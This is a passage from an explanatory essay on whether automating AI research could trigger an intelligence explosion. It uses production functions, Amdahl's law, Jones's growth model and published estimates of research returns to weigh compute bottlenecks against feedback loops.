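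### Why the results differ

These studies leave different amounts of the work to the AI.

| Study | What the AI received | What it had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Two ideas and the tests to compare them on | Which idea wins | Better than chance, and probably than experts |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A problem and a score | Which experiments to run | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |
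| Owen and Bye | A goal and a strong existing method | What to invent, and whether it works | At most 15% of the human gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | An open question | What would count as an answer | Both papers rejected |

The models also differ, but that can't explain everything. Opus 4.8, whose papers the authors rejected, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, not far from the best expert's. So the same model can choose experiments nearly as well as an expert when someone supplies the score, but fail when it has to decide what to measure and which negative results to believe.

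Epoch's test also requires a deep improvement, whereas TasteVal rewards a steady series of shallow and moderate ones. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives adjusting settings as an example of a shallow improvement and Muon as an example of a deep one. Muon is a method that people devised while competing to train a small language model quickly, and it cut training time by 21%.

The studies also held AI to different human standards. TasteVal compared models with experts who had the same budget. Epoch compared them with a published invention, chosen because it had succeeded. Most human teams with 3,000 hours of chip time would presumably also fail to match it, though nobody has tested this. Kirgis and colleagues compared six days of AI work with months of human work, but more time alone might not have helped, since the agents stopped early with money left. Their reviewers also knew that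 an AI had written the papers, and two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail.

I would overrate AI if I relied only on TasteVal, and underrate it if I relied only on the two rejected papers.

### Mathematics as the contrasting case

In mathematics, reasoning alone can settle a question. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI, the models found the proof on 18 October, and a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs, was ready the next day. The Lean check is an early test whose correlation with the truth is essentially one. It takes very few resources to run, and its result doesn't depend on noisy data or on a small test that may mislead.

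How easily results can be checked also affects how a model develops judgement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that models have improved at mathematics and coding by learning from whether their own attempts succeed. They can do this millions of times without waiting for a laboratory. In biology, they may have to rely on slower and noisier results from the physical world.

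Mathematicians still don't know how hard a problem will be, but where thinking is the only input, that doesn't reduce the benefit of speed. They also still have to judge which conjectures are worth proving, because a proof checker can't do that. Easy checking may not be the only reason for AI's success in mathematics. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that companies may have spent more on training models for some subjects than for others, and that they may keep their discoveries in AI research secret.

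AI research falls between mathematics and biology in how much reasoning can replace experiments. The result of a training run follows from its code, data and random seed, so in principle a calculation could predict it exactly. But the only known way to do that in general is to carry out the same arithmetic as the run, which saves no computation. Judgement helps when researchers use it to find an approximation that takes less computation, and they then need experiments to learn how far they can trust it.

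## What if experiments need compute and time that thinking cannot supply?

Suppose a research project takes 60 days of thinking and coding and 40 days of waiting for experiments to finish. If the thinking becomes ten times faster, the project takes 46 days instead of 100, a gain of about 2.2 times. Even instant thinking would leave the 40 days of waiting, so the gain can never exceed 2.5 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the parts of a program that must run in sequence limit the benefit of adding processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

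1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster. The bottom of the fraction is the new duration as a share of the old one: the part that hasn't changed plus the part that has shrunk.

The law describes one project at a time, but a researcher can start another project during the wait. At the old speed, a researcher who always had something to think about could finish a project every 60 days. At ten times the speed, they could finish one every six days, a fully proportional gain. But each project still needs 40 days of computing, so the company would have to run an average of 6.7 experiments at once instead of 0.67, which would take ten times as many chips. Each project would also still take 46 days from start to finish, which matters when the next project depends on its result.

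### Combining labour with compute

Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Let L be research labour and K experiment compute, each equal to one before the speedup and equally important at that point. If the two are perfect substitutes, either can do the other's work, and research output is their average:

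R = ½L + ½K.

Ten times as much labour with the same compute then gives 5.5 times the output. A Cobb-Douglas function, named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, multiplies the inputs instead:

R = L^½ × K^½.

Here a 1% increase in labour raises output by about half a percent, however much labour there already is, so ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the output.

Both are special cases of a more general formula,

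R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes the average, then undoes the power. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ percent more compute per worker. When σ is below one, the scarcer input dominates the average, and adding labour without adding compute eventually achieves almost nothing. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking and half waiting.

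| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 50.5 | None |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Small speedups are weak evidence about which row is right. Doubling labour gives 1.5 times the output with perfect substitutes, 1.41 in the Cobb-Douglas case and 1.33 when σ is 0.5. Research data are so noisy that these results would be hard to tell apart. With 100 times the labour, though, the highest and lowest rows differ by a factor of 25.

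The limit also depends on the starting point. Suppose σ is 0.5 but a company has so many chips and so few researchers that 1% more labour raises output by 0.9% instead of 0.5%. Adding labour alone could then raise its output up to tenfold.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has used a Cobb-Douglas function to model AI progress, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With compute fixed, ten times the labour gives 3.5 times the progress, and ten times the progress requires about 66 times the labour. The exponents are a judgement about AI companies and are most trustworthy for modest changes. The function has no ceiling, so it implies that enough thinking could make up for almost any shortage of compute.

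Holding experiment compute fixed while adding AI researchers is also difficult, because they run on chips too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose AI researchers use 5% of a company's research chips. Running ten times as many would take 50% and cut the compute left for experiments almost in half. In the Cobb-Douglas case with equal exponents, the gain would fall from 3.2 times to 2.3 times. Better algorithms that let each AI researcher run on less compute would avoid this loss.

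### What four companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. If compute can easily replace labour, a company should respond to cheaper chips by buying many more of them per employee. They collected figures on wages, headcount, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all, and fitted the equation

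ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r),

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of the line is the estimate of σ. It came out at 2.58, well above one. With equal starting shares, tenfold labour would then give 4.6 times the output even if nobody bought another chip.

In their second version, Whitfill and Wu used the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its best models as the input, because a useful test may need more compute as those models grow. They divided research compute by training compute, then multiplied by a factor x for how well small runs predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full run, x is 1,000. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from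 zero. The bottom row of the table shows that case, in which extra labour alone achieves nothing.

The two versions give opposite answers because a unit of compute became far cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their scale became more expensive. Meanwhile, companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. Judged by the price of a unit of compute, they were replacing staff with something that had become cheaper. But if the price of a large experiment is what matters, they spent a larger share of their budget on experiments even as these became more expensive, probably because they couldn't manage without them.

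It is hard to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu pointed out that if the first were right, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer, but it changed the answer completely. The second, however, relies on their weakest data. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments the same for every company in every year. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, so the close fit (the equation accounts for 98% of the variation) is much weaker evidence than it seems.

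The ratio of experiment compute to training compute is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as training, rather than a third as much. The two figures probably rest on different definitions of training. An error in the ratio would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

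The estimate of 2.58 also depends heavily on the data and method used. With data only from 2020 onwards, it fell to 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.7. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices another way, it fell to 0.89, just below 1, the line between complements and substitutes. The second version's estimates stayed near or below zero in every check. Neither version measures the effect of faster or better workers separately from the effect of more workers, because companies could hire extra people but could not buy a researcher who thinks ten times as fast.

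### Later attempts to measure the same thing

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call those findings inconclusive. They propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing their progress. Since this would be expensive, a company could vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

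They also describe a shortcut for estimating the elasticity of research output with respect to each input. If a company divides its budget to minimise costs, that elasticity equals the input's share of spending. A company that spends 40% of its research budget on people would get about 0.4% more output from 1% more labour. This holds only if the company can buy as much of each input as it wants. If it can't recruit good researchers fast enough, it will spend less on them than they are worth, and the shortcut will understate the value of labour. The shortcut also estimates only the gain from a small increase, and every row of the table except the last agrees on that gain.

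Other models assume an answer instead of estimating one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) considers the limiting case in which experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress. In that case, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete, and extra labour does not help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the tasks within AI research as complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) between zero and one, but leaves experiment compute to future work.

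### What AI researchers expect

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each of their colleagues, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast. Cognitive labour would rise 900-fold. The company would have extra chips to run the copies, while its compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that the researchers expected AI progress to be roughly 2 to 20 times faster. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint.

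| Researcher | Speedup of one of their own past projects | Progress over the next 3 to 5 years' worth | Progress over 10 or more years' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times | No estimate |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps much more | No estimate | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times | 5 to 10 times |

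All these gains are far from proportional. With Greenblatt's exponents, 900 times the labour would produce about 42 times the progress, more than any of the five researchers expected. The prediction falls if 30 copies are worth less than 30 times one worker. Greenblatt has elsewhere assumed that n parallel workers are worth only n^0.7 times one worker, which would make 30 copies worth about 11 workers and reduce the prediction to 24 times the progress, close to the most optimistic researcher's answer.

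A twofold gain from 900-fold labour fits a σ of 0.5, where more labour would add almost nothing. It also fits a Cobb-Douglas function with a labour exponent of only 0.1, where more labour would keep helping a little. A single estimate at one level of labour can't show which is right, and neither can the researchers' answers over different periods. The fourth researcher expected the gain to shrink over a longer period, as it would if quick improvements ran out, while the first and fifth expected it to grow.

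Five people are a very small sample, and the interviewers found them through their own professional networks. Forethought considered the five most representative of researchers who already expected fairly quick progress.

### Coding, taste and experiments in one model

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the model behind AI 2027 in December 2025, treats coding separately from research taste. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that automating coding lets a company run experiments faster, while automating taste improves how it chooses them and what it learns from them. Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, which are slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.87. Total research effort is throughput multiplied by taste.

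At the model's default settings, ten times as much experiment compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5. A hundred times as many coders, which the model treats as equivalent to making the existing coders ten times as fast, only about doubles it. Unlimited coding labour multiplies research effort by at most about 15, although the plausible range for that ceiling is 2 to about 200. These numbers are based on interviews and small surveys of AI researchers, so they too reflect expert judgement.

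That ceiling doesn't apply to gains from better research taste. In the model, the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of the median one, so large gains require taste beyond the human range. Evidence that AI can already choose some experiments more efficiently than human experts suggests this is possible on well-defined tasks.

The new model predicts that AI will fully automate coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 model did, largely because it assumes smaller gains from AI research tools before that point. But it leaves out the possibility that companies with abundant labour will switch to research that needs fewer chips. Partly for this reason, Eli Lifland, one of its creators, puts the probability that superintelligence arrives less than a year after full automation of coding at 30%, compared with the model's 26%.

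### Getting more from each chip

The interviewers also asked how much faster experiments would go if AI labour improved them in particular ways. The figures below apply only to the experimental part of a project.

| Improvement | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 | Researcher 4 | Researcher 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bugs | 1.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | 1.05 times |
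| Better-designed experiments | 1.15 times | Some gain, but less than from fixing bugs | 2 to 4 times | 2 to 5 times | 1.1 to 1.15 times |
| Smaller experiments where possible | 1.05 times | More than from fixing bugs | 10 times | "Massively" faster | 1.15 to 1.2 times |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a bug. Coding errors waste little time in the largest runs, because teams find most of them at smaller scales first. But a confused question can ruin an experiment even if the code is perfect, and one researcher thought avoiding such mistakes would save a lot. Another doubted that even careful design could much improve on what competent people already do, because noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose the next experiment.

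Stopping weak experiments early could save more compute. Suppose a team has 16 ideas and a full test of each uses one unit of compute. The team could run all 16 for a sixteenth of the full length, continue the best four to a quarter, and finish only the best one. This would use 2.5 units instead of 16, or 6.4 times less. But it works only if early results predict final ones, and quick tests may have misled the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study. The winning idea also still takes as long as a full run, so early stopping saves more compute than time.

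Better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. In *Estimating the relationship between algorithmic improvement and labor production*, Greenblatt responds to the worry that millions of AI researchers would have almost no compute each. If a company uses 20% of its compute to run AI researchers, each has only four times as much compute for experiments as for its own thinking. As algorithms improve, the company can run more researchers, but the compute needed for many experiments falls at the same rate. This includes experiments that involve a fixed number of training steps on a model of given ability. The compute needed to train a model from scratch probably falls more slowly, so those experiments would have to shrink relative to the largest models. Greenblatt considers this somewhat important but not enough to prevent growth by several factors of ten.

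His argument weakens the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, in which better algorithms don't increase the number of full-scale experiments because the company also uses them to build larger models. A company could keep the capability of its test models fixed for a while and use each algorithmic improvement to run more tests. It would learn a lot about models of that capability, but perhaps less about the more capable ones it wants to build next.

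Some work needs few chips. One interviewee gave the examples of writing better prompts, building software around a finished model, and fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning uses only a small part of a company's compute, and that researcher thought a shortage of talent limits it more than a shortage of chips.

### When small experiments mislead

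Writing the code for a small experiment often takes longer than running it, so faster coding would let researchers run many more small experiments. Whether these can replace large experiments depends on how often small-scale results hold at large scale.

Some methods work only once a model is large enough. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A researcher who tested it only on the earlier models could have dropped one of the most useful methods in the field.

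Other methods improve gradually with scale. Suppose method A cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.2 at any scale, while method B's saving grows with the fifth root of training compute and reaches a factor of 4 in the largest models.

| Size of test relative to the largest models | Saving from method A | Saving from method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 1.2 times | 0.6 times (a loss) |
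| 1/1,000 | 1.2 times | 1.0 times |
| 1/100 | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Full size | 1.2 times | 4.0 times |

A team that tests only at a thousandth of full size picks the wrong method, and ten times as many tests at that size would only make it more confident in its mistake. Testing B at each of the three smaller sizes uses about 1.1% of the compute of a full run, and the upward trend points to the right answer. In this example, good judgement about which tests to run replaces almost all the compute. It can't do so for a method that shows no trend until the model passes some threshold.

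History suggests that many valuable methods resemble B. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* tested three well-known improvements whose benefits don't depend on scale. Together they cut compute on a small model by a factor of about 3.5, compared with documented factors of 10 to 50 or more for methods that need a lot of compute before their benefits appear. The two changes found to account for most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency also help more at larger scales. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the researchers behind that finding, suggests that growing compute may have caused much of what looks like algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from related work that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones.

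Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says this strengthens the case for a compute bottleneck, which earlier analyses had largely left out. If the number of chips stopped growing, so would the gains from methods already in use. Researchers would have to find new methods, and small tests would be a poor guide to which ones to pursue. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the same evidence can support either side, depending on the rest of one's model. Companies can already run experiments that were impossibly large a few years ago. If many undiscovered methods would prove useful at the scales now available, faster researchers could find them without more chips.

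### Training runs as a floor on time

A company with plenty of chips still has to wait for its largest training runs. Suppose it spends six months developing improvements and three months training its next model. If the research becomes ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from nine months to 3.6, which is 2.5 times faster. Even instant research could make the cycle only three times faster, because training would still take three months. More chips can shorten a run only up to a point, because training is a long series of updates, each starting from the result of the last.

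The company can continue its research while the new model trains, but the model can't help with that research until its training is finished. This delay limits how fast the cycle can repeat, as factory time does in Chalmers's speed explosion.

The length of a run is partly a choice, though. Suppose algorithms become ten times as efficient before the next run starts. Another three-month run on the same chips would give the new model ten times the effective compute of the last one. A one-month run would still give it 3.3 times as much as the last one, and would finish two months sooner. Faster research makes shorter runs more attractive, because a long run locks in methods that may be out of date before it ends.

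A company can also add new abilities in stages to a model it has already trained, so some discoveries can reach the working model within days or weeks. A new architecture usually requires training a model from the beginning, so the full delay remains.

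## Can a feedback loop outrun diminishing returns?

Ten times as much research labour may speed up AI progress only threefold, because experiments need chips and time. But progress could keep accelerating, because better AI enlarges the workforce that builds the next AI. Even if each improvement takes more work than the last, progress speeds up as long as the workforce grows faster than the amount of work required.

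Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example of diminishing returns in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double how efficiently AI runs, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

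Now suppose the work needed for each doubling rises by only half each time, from two papers to three and then to 4.5. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.1. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The infinite series of doublings would take eight months in total. Something would stop the process before then, such as a physical limit on how efficient software can be.

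### The condition for acceleration

Economists describe this balance with a model of long-run growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. The rate at which A improves is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β),

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to labour, and it is below one if people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, that percentage falls as A rises.

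Once AI does all the research, labour no longer has to come from outside. With a fixed stock of chips, software that runs twice as efficiently supports twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A gives

dA/dt ∝ A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^E, where E = 1 + λ − β.

E is the total elasticity, so a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by E percent. The growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, is proportional to A^(E−1), so each doubling of A takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the last.

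Progress accelerates if E is above one, which happens when λ is greater than β. This is equivalent to r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort. In Eth and Davidson's examples, progress fades when r is 0.63 and accelerates when r is 1.7.

Progress can accelerate even when returns to labour are far less than proportional. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, ten times the labour makes progress only 3.2 times faster, but E is 1.2, so progress accelerates. Proportional returns don't guarantee acceleration. The loop fades if λ is 1 and β is 1.2, because E is 0.8, even though ten times the labour makes progress ten times faster.

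The table shows how long software takes to improve if the first doubling takes six months.

| E | Length of each doubling relative to the last | 32-fold gain | 1,000-fold gain | Million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 23 months | 35 months | 43 months |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 28 months | 52 months | 88 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 32 months | 70 months | 170 months |
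| 0.8 | 1.15 | 40 months | 121 months | 50 years |

A small error in E can change the forecast from accelerating progress to slowing progress, but the two forecasts differ little for the first few years. A 32-fold gain takes 28 months if E is 1.05 and 32 months if E is 0.95. The gap becomes large only after many doublings, when the assumption that E has stayed constant is least safe.

Software can improve quickly even when the feedback loop is fading. Eth and Davidson considered a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves 32-fold in about 300 days.

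### Do harder ideas rule out an explosion?

The evidence that ideas get harder to find is strong. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2022), cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) that research productivity in the chip industry fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, only by spending far more on labour and equipment. In farming, research spending in developed countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

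Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. AI may be better than people at mastering a large body of knowledge, which would remove one cause of falling productivity, but easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research. He argues that even a gradual decline in productivity, compounded over many rounds of self-improvement, would greatly slow growth. He also thinks a claim of long, accelerating growth needs extraordinary evidence.

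Thorstad is right that AI researchers would face harder problems over time, but as he acknowledges, many arguments for an explosion already assume this. The reply is that the workforce compounds too. In the accelerating example, after ten doublings, the next one takes 58 times as many papers as the first, but there are 1,024 times as many researchers to write them.

Thorstad's chip example supports this reply. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings. Research productivity fell 18-fold while the pace of progress held steady, which implies that research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. That puts r at about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates, about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for AI chips. Better chips did little of the research, so the workforce grew only as fast as companies could pay for it, and chip progress didn't explode. These estimates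 count spending on equipment as well as labour, and r for labour alone would be lower.

The reply doesn't answer all of Thorstad's case. He also objects that one process that resists improvement can hold back all the others, and a high r doesn't prevent this. And he disputes the claim that machines will become many times more intelligent than people, whereas the example only produces more copies of the same researcher.

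### Estimates of r for AI software

Eth and Davidson started from Epoch AI's estimates of r for separate kinds of software. The central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a kind of optimisation), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures leave out much of the progress from new abilities and from work done after a model's main training, so Eth and Davidson raised r to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and a loop running on fixed hardware would lack that help. Both adjustments are judgements, and each changes r by up to a factor of two, which is enough to move many of the estimates across the threshold of one.

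Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, made newer estimates of r, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. They estimated r at 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). For reinforcement learning, the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71.

The researchers described both their data and their model as flawed. Counting papers on language leaves out research in other fields that language models draw on. For example, a widely used design feature of the Transformer owed much to work on computer vision. If effort in those other fields grew more slowly than in language research, the true r would be higher. The researchers also had only an average rate of software progress, not a record of how it varied over time.

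Their other method used figures for OpenAI from late 2022 onwards. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r is about 0.96.

Even an r above one may not be enough to outrun diminishing returns if experiment compute stays fixed. If research input follows a Cobb-Douglas function in which compute has a two-thirds share, extra labour counts for only a third as much. Ho and Whitfill calculated that this would divide all their estimates of r by three and put every one below one, with the language-model estimate falling from 1.89 to 0.63. The reduction would be smaller if better algorithms also meant that experiments needed less compute, as Greenblatt expects.

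Chan and colleagues read the same estimates more favourably. They averaged the exponents across the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so E was 1.39 and each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, at which point a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

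That calculation also depends on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill called unrealistic when earlier estimates implied it. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, the tenfold speedup takes 23 months, and if λ is 0.5, it takes 44 months. *Lossy self-improvement* makes a sceptical prediction that roughly corresponds to a low λ, in which adding agents and compute to a problem brings more loss and repetition, and progress looks closer to linear than exponential.

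Chan and colleagues see four frictions that could weaken the feedback loop: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a fixed time, such as training runs. An estimate of r covers only diminishing returns. They consider the evidence on compute mixed and the evidence on hard-to-automate tasks indirect, and they find no direct evidence on how much fixed-time processes would matter.

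Chan and colleagues also gave a reason to expect fast progress even if the feedback loop later fades. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, AI as good as an expert could do the work of 20 million researchers, though they allowed for a tenfold error in either direction. A leading company now employs thousands. That jump would raise the starting speed of progress, while E determines whether the speed then grows or shrinks.

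The jump may be smaller than expected from the headcount, because copying an AI system adds labour but not necessarily insight. Ho and Whitfill remarked that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world. They also warned that economists had tested Jones's model on economies growing by a few per cent a year. With unlimited researchers, the model implies unlimited progress within minutes, even though some discoveries can only be made after others.

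### Measuring the loop link by link

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback into links and give each an elasticity, without assuming that AI has already automated all research. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements to algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its links' elasticities. The total elasticity E is the strength of the loop plus the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which is 1 − β in Jones's model.

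Suppose that 1% better algorithms raise capability by 2%, and that 1% more capability raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by 0.3%. The loop's strength is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Adding a direct effect of 0.3 gives an E of 0.9, so progress fades. Strengthening either link by a fifth raises E to 1.02. If either link is zero, the loop's strength is also zero.

The feedback loop needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, as distinct from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. AI could improve quickly at shortening training runs, coding and proving theorems, where results are easy to check, but much more slowly at work that depends on scarce data. If so, a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms would not bring a matching acceleration in the economy unless the narrow gains spilled over into broad capabilities.

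To estimate the loop's strength, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. They took algorithmic efficiency and research inputs to each be tripling every year, so r was one. They also estimated that a model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time its effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). The loop can sustain itself only if those 6.5 points raise research effort by the same factor, or about 15% per point.

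The best available figures fall short of that threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

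Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. It also measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. But 9% is an average, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the earlier ones. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

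The threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table applies the same formula to other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list and keeps everything else the same.

| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (main training stage, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (main training stage, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
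| 3 times (the figure they used) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (whole development process) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (whole development process) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. OpenAI's rapid increase in computing for coding agents suggests that research inputs have recently grown more than threefold a year. If so, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

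These calculations also hold the number of chips fixed. In practice, better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data, which adds another feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to work more slowly than the one through better algorithms.

Other writers have drawn opposite conclusions from this work. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He attributes this estimate to a model from the Elasticity Institute, the research group of Cunningham and all his co-authors. Under their formula, a loop that weak would mean that the 16-point rise had multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6. That is plausible if the engineers overestimated their gains and compute limited what they could do with them. Naam still expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other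 technologies.

Chan and colleagues cite the same paper for the view that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The figures suggest that the loop was below the threshold on average over those 16 points, but they don't show how far below it is now. Naam's factor of five to ten is too precise for data this poor.

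### More researchers and more capable ones

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, considers it implausible that enough first-year students could together outdo the best researcher in the field, as they could in Jones's model. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, he separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research each chip delivers on those tasks.

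Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and an explosion requires both to be above one. If only efficiency improves quickly, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that still need people slow overall progress. If only capability improves quickly, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and total AI labour doesn't grow.

His estimate for efficiency was 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The compute needed to run AI at a given level of performance had fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff had grown about 2.4-fold.

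Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated capability from task length. METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI completes in half of its attempts, and since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After he removed the part of the trend due to growing compute, his estimate was 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This assumes that AI will eventually manage tasks of any length. If some essential part of research can't be automated however short the task, the estimate is too high.

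When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both figures exceeded one in 49% of cases. The lower of the two had a median of 0.99, just below the threshold. He cautioned that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. The model also leaves out experiment compute, and including it could lower the share.

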